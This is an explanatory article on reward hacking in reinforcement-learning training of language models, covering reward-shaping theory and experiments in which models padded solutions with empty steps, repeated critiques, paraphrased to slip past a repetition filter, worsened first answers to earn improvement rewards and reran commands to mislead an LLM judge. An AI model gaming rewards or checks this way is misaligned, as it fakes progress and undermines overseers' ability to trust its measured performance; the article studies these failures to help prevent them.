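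OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI's researchers had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The program they trained instead circled in a lagoon, timing its turns to hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

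The boat's targets reappeared after being hit, so each hit was a new event under the game's rules. A page region doesn't reappear, but a step reward that adds up scores without checking for duplicates counts each repeat as a new event too. Rewarding each target only once would have stopped the circling, but according to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), even a one-time bonus can change which course of action gets the most reward. For example, a model might still go out of its way to get the bonus.

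### Rewarding progress so that loops cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add guidance without changing what is best. Their setting is a Markov decision process: a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of where each action leads, and a reward that depends only on the current move. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The designer assigns every state a number Φ, its potential, and adds this bonus to each move from state s to state s′:

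F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. The theorem is that a policy is optimal with the bonus if and only if it is optimal without it.

The reason is easiest to see when γ = 1. Over a route through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the bonuses add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle of the sum appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes, leaving only the first and last potentials. If the route is a loop, it starts and ends in the same state, so the total bonus is zero.

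In Klassen's example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. A move forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a move back now loses 3. A detour therefore lowers the total by 2 points, as it did without the bonus, and every route from the first position to the goal earns the same net bonus of 9 points. With discounting, the potentials in the middle still cancel and the last one shrinks toward zero as the route gets longer, so every policy loses the same starting potential.

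The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The potential depends only on the state, so the state has to contain everything the potential uses.
- The bonus uses the same discount factor as the rest of the reward.
- Without discounting, every policy must eventually reach a final state, and that state's potential must be zero. (Klassen's goal has 9, but subtracting 9 from every potential would leave all the bonuses unchanged.)

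Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive constant, can make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the environment. The bicycle's original bonus is an example, and DeepMind (2020) explains the boat's behaviour in the same way.

The condition on final states is very restrictive when applied to page regions. Let the state be the text the model has written so far, and let Φ be the total score of the distinct regions in it. The three-region search earns bonuses of 0.45, 0.38 and 0.28, while the repeated region earns 0.45, 0 and 0. But the potential must return to zero when the output ends, so the last token of the search loses 1.11 and the last token of the repetitive rollout loses 0.45. Both totals are therefore zero, and the outcome version of GRPO, which compares only totals, would learn nothing from the evidence.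 A method that credits each step separately could still use the bonuses as a changing baseline, but they would only help it find good answers sooner. The theorem preserves the original objective, so if that objective rewards only the answer, the bonuses add no lasting reward for a trail of evidence.

Some recent methods for language models keep the telescoping without this last subtraction. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), the potential is a model's score for the reasoning so far, and the bonuses add up to the score of the finished response. Adding steps that leave the score unchanged earns no bonus. But the finished score differs between responses, so this bonus alone can still favour a worse answer with better-scoring reasoning. In *SHAPE* (2026), the potential is an estimate of how close the reasoning is to a solution, and the method also applies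 a discount that depends on length. If the estimate is sound, a repeated step that brings the solution no closer should gain little.

### Diminishing returns and the need for a history

The simplest way to reward evidence for its own sake while ignoring copies is to pay each region's score the first time only. Mathematicians have a general name for such rewards. A function F that assigns a value to a set of items is submodular if an item adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set that contains it:

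F(A ∪ {v}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {v}) − F(B), whenever A is part of B and v is not in B

A plain sum over citations satisfies this with equality, because each citation is worth the same whatever came before. Counting each region once makes the second copy worth nothing. The definition also covers partial overlap. In the earlier IoU example, two squares of area 100 share half their area. If the reward is the total area that the boxes cover, the first square adds 100 and the second adds 50.

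*Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues, 2023) brought these rewards into reinforcement learning. One of its tasks is to collect fruit from a grid, with a quota for each kind. The reward for each kind is the smaller of the number collected and the quota, which is the same formula as BLEU's clipped count. The paper's algorithm credits each action with its marginal gain, the amount by which it raises F. These gains also telescope, so they add up to F for the whole sequence, with nothing subtracted at the end.

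They compared this algorithm with ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives the same reward each time the program visits a state. In a simulation of a drone surveying gorilla nests, the ordinary version kept returning to one area with many nests. A simulated race car that earned points for the track it could see stayed near the start, and a four-legged robot learned to stand still. The algorithm that used marginal gains surveyed more nests, drove round the track and explored its surroundings. The two versions used the same training method and differed in how they rewarded repeat visits, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of counting once, but none of the programs was a language model.

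Under such a reward, whether a region earns 0.45 or 0 depends on every earlier citation, so the current box and sentence aren't enough to calculate it. Including the history in the state restores the usual setting. Ng and colleagues did this for a grid where the program had to pick up four numbered flags in order, so the state only needed to record how many flags it had. If the items can come in any order, the record has to distinguish every combination. Twenty regions have 2²⁰ combinations, just over a million, and each extra region doubles the number.

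A language model avoids part of this difficulty because its input already includes everything it has written. In Prajapat and colleagues' tests, memory mattered most in a building with two rooms joined by a corridor. A policy given only its current position and the time explored mainly one side, while one given its history learned to explore the other room too. The scoring program also needs the history, but it can get it by reading the finished output. LAT's overlap cap already does this by comparing every pair of boxes.

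Prajapat and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible reward on every such problem. For a less general case, they guarantee a fraction of 1 − c, where c measures how far an item's value can fall once the program has other items. If the reward counts each item only once, an exact duplicate is worth nothing, so c is 1 and the guaranteed fraction is zero. For problems where any state can follow any other, which resembles a free choice of regions on a page, one of their algorithms guarantees 1 − 1/e of the best reward, or about 63%. That proof covers simple tables of probabilities, not neural networks. *Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph* (2025) still described the literature on the subject as limited.

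### When improving the proxy can never do harm

Counting once removes one exploit, but a designer would prefer a reward with no exploits at all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when that is possible. Let J₁(π) be the average proxy reward of a policy π and J₂(π) its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

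J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that moving from π to π′ improves the proxy and makes the true result worse. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" first gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot always either cleans a room or doesn't. It becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 on average under both rewards, while cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the first policy higher, although the second is better for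 the owner.

The main theorem generalises this. If the policies include all ways of choosing actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

A simple version of the proof uses a weighted coin. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. A coin toss at the start can choose between these two policies, and raising the chance of choosing the best one from 0% to 100% gives a scale from worst to best under both rewards. Suppose another policy matches the 60% point on the proxy's scale but the 40% point on the true scale. The 50% coin toss then has a lower proxy reward and a higher true reward than this policy, so the pair is hackable, which contradicts the assumption. Every policy must therefore sit at the same point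 on both scales, so the rewards rank policies identically. Skalse and colleagues use a geometric argument to extend the result to policies that can't toss a coin at the start and remember the result.

The weighted total of a composite reward is itself a single reward, so the theorem applies to it whatever the weights. Suppose the total is w times the share of correct answers plus the mean step score. For the three regions in the table, a model that searches has a mean step score of 0.37, and one that repeats has 0.45. The repeating model scores higher overall whenever its loss of accuracy, multiplied by w, is less than 0.08. With w = 1, its accuracy can be almost 8 percentage points lower and its total will still be higher. With w = 10, the margin shrinks to 0.8 points, but it never reaches zero. Removing the step score eliminates the advantage of repeating but leaves a reward that ignores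 evidence, so a model with no evidence would outscore a slightly less accurate model with evidence.

Verma saw this kind of trade-off when training a search agent on a weighted sum of rewards. The scores for grounding, cost and redundancy improved while the share of exactly correct answers fell, because the other terms were easier to raise. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such shortcuts partly to the addition itself, because a fixed weighted sum can give quite different combinations of scores the same total even if each reward is valid. Finding a policy that no other policy beats on every score at once is not enough either. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that the true objective may be something none of the scores measures.

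The theorem shows that a harmful change is possible, not that training will find one. Skalse and colleagues stress this and call their definition arguably too strict. Two reward functions count as hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite orders, even by a tiny margin and even if training would never reach either policy. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states. Text with a maximum length meets that condition, but a real network can't represent every possible policy over those texts, so the theorem may not strictly apply to it.

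Some restrictions on the possible policies can help. Considering only policies that come close to the highest proxy reward doesn't, because the theorem still holds for them. Skalse and colleagues showed that a useful unhackable proxy generally exists if the number of possible policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that result. For instance, with just two policies of different true value, any unhackable proxy that distinguishes them has to rank them as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues conclude that, in practice, designers must limit the possible policies or the amount of optimisation, or find an alternative to maximising a reward. GRPO's cap on each update and its penalty for drifting from the starting model are loose limits of this sort.

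*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition. The proxy and the true reward must be correlated on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. This definition ignores harmless reversals, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it as less strict than the definition of Skalse and colleagues. A model that repeats boxes is also not hacking under this definition if its answers improve enough to outweigh the lost evidence.

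## Training experiments on repeated reasoning steps

A sum of step scores rewards repetition, but a model may not learn to repeat steps during training. Several groups have tested whether it does, mostly on mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer. Most of their step scores come from a process reward model rather than a rule. This matters little here because the scorer normally stays fixed while the language model trains, so the language model can exploit any mistake the scorer makes consistently.

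### Padding a correct solution

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, asked whether step scores add anything useful to a reward for correct answers. They trained their process reward model on automatic labels. For each step of a sample solution, a language model wrote eight continuations, and the step counted as correct if any of them reached the right answer. A copy of a correct step also counts as correct, because the model can still reach the answer after it.

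To examine the scoring on its own, they took a correct solution and padded it. The problem concerns Tom, who has 220 baseball cards, wants to keep at least half and must divide the rest equally among five brothers. The solution takes three steps and gives 110. They padded it in three ways:

- adding nonsense steps at the end, such as "Step done." and "Step end."
- repeating the second step
- repeating the last sentence, "The answer is: 110"

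Under a plain sum of step scores, the version padded with nonsense steps and the version that repeated a middle step would both earn far more reward than the original. This calculation involved no training, so the flaw lies in the scoring itself.

Two common corrections didn't solve the problem. Subtracting a penalty for every step still left a large gain from the nonsense and the repeated middle step, presumably because each copy added more to the score than the penalty subtracted. Averaging the step scores instead of summing them failed when the last sentence was repeated enough times.

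### From a flawed score to a worse model

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, with proximal policy optimization. A correct answer earned 5 points, and each step added a score between 0 and 1. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. "Greedy" means the model always chose the most probable token, and "sampled" means it chose tokens at random according to their probabilities. An epoch is one pass through the training questions.

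| Reward during training | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correct answers only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| With raw step scores, after one epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| With normalised step scores, after two epochs | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| With normalised step scores, after five epochs | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| With Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| With Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

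Training with raw step scores more than halved greedy accuracy. Gao and colleagues report the result after one epoch because the model got even worse later. Normalising the scores, as DeepSeek had done in *DeepSeekMath*, only delayed the collapse until the third epoch.

During the run with raw scores, the solutions contained more and more steps. In one example, the model has to find the tenth term of a number sequence. It writes steps such as "Find known numbers." and "Solve.", which contain no mathematics but score above 0.9. Later steps consist of a single word or an emoji. Those shown near the end score only 0.12 to 0.20, but even at 0.12 each, 42 such steps add as much to the reward as a correct answer. The whole output received 146.42 points.

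The runs with and without raw step scores used the same model, questions and algorithm, and the 19-point difference between them is far too large to be chance, so the step scores caused the collapse. It is less certain how much of the collapse was repetition in the strict sense, because Gao and colleagues counted the steps but not how many were copies.

The result also comes from a small model that is now several generations old. The later experiments in this section used models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, on tasks with answers a program can check. None of these experiments can show how often a much larger model, or one trained on open-ended work, would learn the same behavior. Without an answer key, the drop in accuracy would have gone unnoticed and the rising reward would have looked like progress.

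### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to stop the total from growing with the number of steps. Let sₖ be the score of step k in a solution with K steps. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

rₖ = min(sₖ − η, 0)

A good step earns nothing and a bad one loses something, so extra steps can't raise the total. Delta instead gives each step the difference between its own score and the next one's:

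rₖ = sₖ − sₖ₊₁ if k < K − 1

rₖ = sₖ if k = K − 1

rₖ = 0 if k = K

The last step earns nothing because the reward for a correct answer already covers it. In a solution with five steps, the rewards add up to

(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + (s₃ − s₄) + s₄ + 0 = s₁

The sum telescopes as in potential-based shaping, but with the signs reversed, so the first step's score is left over. An invented four-step solution shows the effect of both methods. Its steps score 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, and the threshold for Clip is 0.75.

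| Solution | Raw sum | Clip | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| Two extra copies of the step that scores 0.7 | 4.4 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| Two extra copies of the step that scores 0.8 | 4.6 | −0.2 | 0.9 |

Clip penalises copies of a weak step but is indifferent to copies of a good one. Delta is indifferent to both.

Delta can still favour adding a step over finishing, which these totals don't show. The update for a step depends on the rewards from that step onwards, not on the total for the whole solution. Gao and colleagues prove that under Delta, these rewards add up to the step's own score plus the reward for the answer, or just the reward for the answer if the step is the last. At any point in a solution, another step that scores 0.8 therefore gets 0.8 points more credit than finishing would. Applying Clip before Delta removes this advantage, because no clipped score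 is above zero. In practice, Delta was stable even without Clip.

The combination reached 31.44%, compared with 11.16% with the raw scores and 30.58% with no step scores. Most of its gain over the raw scores, 19.42 of 20.28 points, therefore only reverses the drop they caused. The remaining 0.86 points could be chance, since the MATH test has 5,000 problems and the standard error of each result is about 0.65 points.

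Results for five other models make a small benefit more plausible. Across all six models, adding the corrected step scores changed greedy accuracy by between −0.42 and +0.86 points compared with rewarding answers alone. Sampled accuracy rose for every model, by 0.41 to 1.84 points. The corrected scores appear to help mainly by making good answers more consistent.

### Replacing the sum with the minimum

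Cheng and colleagues call their version of the minimum PURE. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get zero. To fit this into ordinary training code, which adds rewards up, they multiply each step's score by a weight:

rᵢ* = rᵢ · e^(−rᵢ/T) ÷ (sum of e^(−rⱼ/T) over all steps j)

The parameter T controls how strongly the weights favour low scores. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.7. With T = 0.1, the value used in training, the third step gets more than 99.99% of the weight, so the weighted scores add up to almost exactly −0.5, and adding copies of the high-scoring steps barely changes the total.

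One experiment compared the sum and the minimum of the step scores as rewards, using the same scorer and the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, whether or not the reward also included some answer checks. By step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps.

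The minimum postponed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Every run that relied on step scores alone eventually failed. In one run, the share of correct answers dropped sharply at training step 270 while the step reward kept rising. This version's best checkpoint before the failure averaged 48.3 on the five benchmarks (the paper gives 49.3, but its five individual scores average 48.3). A model trained only on answer checks also averaged 48.3.

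Checking the answers to about 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept the run that used the minimum stable and raised its average score to 53.3. Most of this gain comes from AMC23, a test with only 40 questions, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. The evidence for stability is therefore stronger than the evidence for improvement in mathematics.

Cheng and colleagues saw three kinds of reward hacking:

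- **Planning without solving.** One problem asks for the sum of three trigonometric terms. The model writes seven steps about which identities to use and never calculates anything. This happened with the sum, because planning steps scored higher than attempts at a solution.
- **One enormous step.** The program separates steps at blank lines, so the model stopped writing blank lines. The cause was a baseline that penalised solutions with more steps.
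- **No steps at all.** The model replies "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or writes nothing. The scorer reads from left to right and can't tell that no solution will follow, so it gives such a reply a high score.

The planning steps are padding and the other two failures avoid steps, so none of the three is literal repetition. A minimum-based reward favours short outputs, and the empty replies are an extreme case of this. They were the most common failure when training relied on step scores alone.

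Literal repetition appeared in a separate run, in which Cheng and colleagues doubled the step rewards and also checked some answers. Up to training step 360, all the long, repetitive solutions were wrong. At step 361, a few passed the answer check and were rewarded for it, so a gate that required a correct answer would not have blocked them. Training collapsed at step 365, after five updates of 512 solutions each.

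The researchers treated highly repetitive solutions as wrong even if the answer was right, using a program that detected long identical stretches of text. This helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the program couldn't recognise. A filter for exact copies can therefore push a model towards paraphrase, although this evidence comes from a single type of run.

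### Tracking repetition alongside accuracy

Gao and colleagues inferred repetition from the number of steps and a few examples. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, measured it throughout training. Their repeat score is the share of adjacent word pairs or of three-word sequences in an output that duplicate earlier ones, whichever is larger. For example, "the answer is the answer is" contains five word pairs, of which three are different, so its score is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

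Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained without any answer checks, using either a standard process reward model or one trained to rank steps. With both, the reward climbed quickly, the outputs became very long, the repeat score came close to its maximum of 1, and accuracy fell. The paper plots these results as curves without giving figures. The failure is much easier to identify from the four measures together than from accuracy alone.

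One sample output begins with a sensible solution to a problem about an arithmetic sequence. It then starts over, writes the heading "Sum of the first 9 terms" several times and ends in fragments such as "Let9". Another starts with a counting problem, then repeats sentences about the values of a function that isn't in the question. These models no longer produced usable output, unlike a model that cites one good box at every step.

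Zhang and colleagues' own method, Conditional Reward Modeling, estimates for each step the probability h that the solution goes wrong there, given that it was sound before. The step's reward is

r = log(1 − h)

If three steps have error probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.02, their rewards are −0.051, −0.105 and −0.020. The total, −0.177, is the logarithm of 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 0.84, the estimated probability that the whole solution is correct. No step's reward can exceed zero, so a fourth step that repeats the third cannot raise the total and probably lowers it slightly. The reward formula comes from potential-based shaping but omits the final subtraction that would make all totals equal.

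With this reward, the model remained stable and reached 77.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. Training on answer checks alone gave 76.2%, and training with the two other scorers gave 71.6% and 72.0%. All the scorers were trained on the same data, so the comparison is fairly direct.

However, preventing positive rewards is not sufficient. When Zhang and colleagues took the logarithm of the other two scorers' outputs, no step could earn more than zero, and the models again learned to avoid steps by writing very short answers. They also tried r = 1 − h, which gives every step a positive reward and should therefore favour longer outputs, but the outputs became shorter here too. All three variants scored 71.4% on MATH-500. The quality of the scorer and the details of training evidently matter as well as the sign of the reward.

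### Credit up to the first mistake

*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids scoring every step by having a second language model, the teacher, find the first mistake in each wrong solution. Tokens before that mistake get more credit than those after it. The teacher also solves the problem itself, and if its answer is wrong, the method uses ordinary GRPO for that question.

Let A₊ be the usual GRPO advantage of a correct solution and A₋ that of a wrong one. Cliff assigns these advantages:

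- every token of a correct solution: A₊ − b
- tokens before the first mistake in a wrong solution: λA₊ − b
- tokens from the first mistake onwards: A₋ − b

The designer chooses λ, and b is set so that the average advantage over all tokens in the group is zero. Suppose a group has one correct and one wrong solution, each 300 tokens long, with A₊ = 1, A₋ = −1 and the mistake halfway through the wrong solution. If λ = 0, b is 0.25, so each token gets +0.75 in the correct solution, −0.25 in the wrong one before the mistake, and −1.25 after it. If λ = 1, b is 0.5, and the tokens before the mistake get +0.5 each, the same as those in the correct solution, so a model could gain by padding the part before its mistake.

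Han and colleagues give two conditions that together rule out a gain from lengthening alone:

1. A correct solution always has a higher total advantage than a wrong one. This holds if λ is less than the average length of correct solutions divided by the maximum length, which was about 0.3 in their runs.
2. A wrong solution can't raise its total advantage by lengthening the part before the mistake. This holds if λA₊ − b is zero or negative.

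Because b was only about 0.05, the second condition requires λ to be close to zero, and they set it to exactly zero. Their analysis covers groups in which b is positive. If the wrong solution in the example were 900 tokens long, with the mistake still at token 150, b would be −0.375, and each token before the mistake would get +0.375 even with λ = 0. The update as a whole would then favour shorter outputs but still reward padding before the mistake.

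The experiments tested three values of λ on a four-billion-parameter model. The table gives the average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems and the average output length.

| Training | Accuracy | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 61.68% | 1,279 |
| Cliff, λ = 0 | 65.66% | 1,506 |
| Cliff, λ = 0.5 | 64.67% | 1,481 |
| Cliff, λ = 1 | 63.98% | 1,959 |

Training with λ = 1 produced the longest outputs, as expected from the analysis, and they were less accurate than those with λ = 0. A λ of 0.5 is above the safe limit for the first condition and would normally break the second as well, but it didn't produce longer outputs than λ = 0. Breaking the conditions makes padding possible but not certain. Han and colleagues don't consider the second condition strictly necessary, since extra steps before a mistake may be real progress and deserve credit.

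The teacher decides whether a step is progress or padding, and is instructed to treat repetition and gibberish as mistakes. In a test on 100 solutions, teachers given a correct reference solution agreed with the automatic check on 91 to 93 of them. On average, they placed the first mistake within four sentences of where human experts did. The researchers don't report separately how well the teachers recognised repetition. A solution that reaches the length limit also counts as wrong from its first token, so a model can't earn credit by repeating sound statements until it runs out of space.

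### Spoiling the first answer to earn more for the second

Rewarding improvement avoids rewarding copies, but a model that also produces the starting point can get more reward by making that starting point worse. Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*, when they trained a vision-language model to find parts of objects, such as the handle of a mug. The model draws a box around the whole object, then an initial box around the part. It critiques the initial box and draws a final one. The reward depends partly on how much the final box improves on the initial one.

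When Mehrab and colleagues rewarded improvement over the first box alone, the IoU of the first boxes fell towards zero. A worse first box allows a larger improvement. If the first box has an IoU of 0.7 with the reference box and the final one has 0.8, the improvement is 0.1. If the first box has an IoU of 0 and the final box is the same, the improvement is 0.8.

Potential-based shaping would have avoided this because it also counts the change from the question to the first answer, so a bad first answer would lose exactly as much reward at that step as it gained at the next. The improvement reward counts only the change from the first answer to the second.

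The fix was to add an outside standard of comparison. Before training, the researchers ran SAM3, an existing image-segmentation model, on every training question and stored the IoU of its boxes. The improvement reward became

R = max(0, final IoU − max(first IoU, λ · SAM3's IoU))

where λ is a scaling factor. Suppose λ is 1 and SAM3 reaches 0.6 on this image. A final box with 0.8 now earns at most 0.2, however bad the first one was. The model could still gain 0.1 by lowering its first box from 0.7 to 0.6, so the fix limits the incentive without removing it. A separate reward for the accuracy of the first box works against what remains.

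With both in place, the model revised its boxes often early in training and usually improved them. Its first boxes then became more accurate until they nearly matched the final ones, and it mostly stopped revising. After training, a single answer was almost as accurate as the full procedure, with an average IoU of 75.40% against 75.56% on the test closest to the training data.

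## Reports of repetition from other training runs

Developers have also run into repetition while training models for other purposes: a model that writes critiques, agents that repair software, and agents that play visual games. A controlled study of agents rewarded for their predictions adds a case in which the agent ended up repeating its last action almost every time. (The lead authors of the four papers are all named Wang, but they are different people.)

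### Identical critiques from a judging model

Some developers train language models with the help of a generative reward model, a second model that reads two answers to the same question, writes a critique and picks the better answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained such a model. With only two options, a model can easily pick the right one for bad reasons. They estimate that 26% of the correct choices by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came with a flawed critique. They therefore added a step reward for critiques that resemble one a person had written about the same two answers:

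R = 1 + λ · R(step) if the choice is right

R = 0 if the choice is wrong

R = −1 if the format is invalid

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. To calculate the step reward, another language model, GPT-5 mini, lists the main arguments in both critiques and counts the matches.

The first version used recall, the share of the human's arguments that also appear in the model's critique. The model learned to write far too many arguments, and its benchmark results got worse while the training reward rose. This is the listing exploit, in which the items are all different. Wang and colleagues replaced recall with the F1 score, which also takes account of precision, the share of the model's arguments that match:

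F1 = 2 · precision · recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The step reward is 1 if F1 exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If the human makes two points and the model makes ten, including both of those, recall is 1 but precision is 0.2, so F1 is 0.4 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.33 and the reward is 0.

Recall had looked like the better choice before training. On 49 critiques that the researchers labelled by hand, a recall score from Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate method, agreeing with the labels 46 times. But those critiques came from a model that had never been trained on recall, so the test couldn't reveal the weakness.

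Repetition appeared during longer training with F1. The model kept writing the same critique, its outputs became extremely long, and the step reward climbed while the outcome reward fell. In response, GPT-5 mini's instructions were changed so that it first checks whether a critique repeats a point and, if so, gives it a score of zero.

It isn't clear why the copies earned any reward. The published instructions tell GPT-5 mini to count distinct arguments and match each one only once, so a copy shouldn't raise F1. GPT-5 mini may have miscounted when the text was long and repetitive. Alternatively, a separately trained model may have overrated repetitive critiques. Only 36,255 of the 164,062 comparisons in the main training set had a human critique, and this model predicted the step reward for the rest. If it was the part exploited, the new instruction would help only indirectly, by changing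 the scores used to train it.

The outcome reward fell even though the combined reward already had a gate that withheld the step reward after a wrong choice. A gate doesn't stop a model from giving up some accuracy to earn the step reward more often. Suppose λ is 1 and a model chooses correctly 75% of the time, earning the step reward on 40% of its correct choices. Its average reward is 0.75 × 1.4 = 1.05. A repetitive model that chooses correctly only 60% of the time but earns the step reward on every correct choice averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

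The paper describes the episode in a short appendix. It doesn't report how often the model repeated itself or any separate test of the new instruction. The finished 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.4% on seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% without the step reward. The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%. The step reward was probably worth keeping, but this comparison can't show how much the repetition check contributed.

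### Rerunning commands to satisfy a judge

Software agents offer a better test, because researchers trained one version with a repetition penalty and one without. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, trained agents that fix bugs and carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal. An agent first writes a plan, and the training system divides the agent's work into stages such as reproducing the bug, writing the fix and checking it. Each stage has conditions that must hold when it ends. Programs check some of them, and a language model judges the rest.

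The judge created an opening for repetition. Suppose a condition requires the agent to try a fix, test it and try again. An agent could run the same test command several times without changing anything, and the judge might take this for repeated attempts. Wang and colleagues therefore added fixed rules that penalise individual steps, including:

- running the same command for the third time in a row
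- rerunning a command within a stage when nothing has changed in between
- commands that do nothing, such as waiting
- commands that only print a fixed text

These rules can only take reward away. A bonus for good commands would have given the agent something else to collect by repetition.

The total reward has three parts. The outcome α is 1 if the agent solves the task and −1 if it doesn't. The stage reward β is 1 or −1, with a weight of 0.5 in successful rollouts and 0.2 in failed ones. If a step breaks one of the rules, its reward drops to −1 unless it was already lower.

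| Task | Stage | Ordinary step | Penalised step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | Passed | 1.5 | −1 |
| Solved | Failed | 0.5 | −1 |
| Not solved | Passed | −0.8 | −1 |
| Not solved | Failed | −1.2 | −1.2 |

A pointless repeat therefore lowers the reward by 2.5 points in an otherwise perfect solution, but has no effect in a failed stage of a failed attempt. The stage rewards and penalties apply only when none or at least 75% of a task's rollouts succeed. In all other groups, the agent receives only α, so it can repeat commands without a penalty but gains nothing by misleading the judge.

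A 9-billion-parameter model was trained for 30 steps with and without the penalty. On SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, it solved 44.0% before training, 56.0% after training with the penalty and 49.4% after training without it. The version trained without the penalty repeated commands 66.8% more often than the model had before training, and made 18.7% more tool calls than the version trained with the penalty. It printed fixed messages and reread the same files, filling its limited context with text that didn't help.

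This is direct evidence that the stage reward encouraged repetition and that the penalty reduced it. The effect on the success rate is less certain, because the 6.6-point gap on 500 tasks is about twice its standard error and each version was trained only once. The version without the penalty still did better than the untrained model, so it wouldn't count as reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, which requires a result worse than the starting point.

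The repetition count also covers only behaviour that the rules recognise, which the model with the penalty almost never showed. An agent could avoid the rules by changing a command slightly each time, much as the mathematics model switched to near-synonyms when a filter blocked exact copies. The paper doesn't report a search for such variants.

A model in training can exploit even a fairly accurate judge. Wang and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.1 to audit 5,912 stage rewards, and the audit flagged 4.84% as wrong, often because the judge had received only part of a long record. A 5% error rate is tolerable if the errors are random, but not if one kind of behaviour reliably causes them.

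### Stock descriptions in visual games

Repetition can also occur across outputs, with a model using much the same text in every situation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VAGEN*, observed something close to this in vision-language agents trained to solve box-pushing puzzles, find objects in a simulated house and control a robot arm. On every turn, the agent describes what it sees, reasons about what to do, predicts what it will see next and then acts. The reward for a turn is a sum:

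r = r(description and prediction) + r(format) + r(task)

In most of the games, a language model compares the description and the prediction with the true state of the game, and each can earn up to 0.5 per turn. Solving the task earns a larger reward, such as 10. With a task reward of 10, ten turns of perfect descriptions and predictions would earn as much as solving the task.

Wang and colleagues first tried scoring the similarity between the image and the text with an encoder called CLIP, but they dropped the score because it wasn't sensitive enough to positions and shapes. LAT's similarity test uses a different encoder but belongs to the same family of methods, so CLIP's weakness is a reason to doubt that the test can reliably distinguish a precise box from a vague one.

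In some settings, the agents developed generic descriptions that satisfied the language-model judge without showing that they had understood the particular scene. This was most noticeable with a training method that gives each turn its own credit, which the researchers take as a sign of how effectively that method raises the reward. They write that they found several ways to reduce the problem.

They identified the reward hacking by reading the agents' responses, which were varied and detailed early in training and later became short and formulaic. But responses also became formulaic in runs without the reward for descriptions, so a stock phrase alone is weak evidence of reward hacking. It may simply be an efficient way to describe a familiar scene. In a box-pushing puzzle, for example, the scene stays the same when the agent walks into a wall, so repeating the last description is correct.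 A rule against repeated text would penalise that answer. Distinguishing it from a stock phrase that no longer fits requires comparing the description with the true state.

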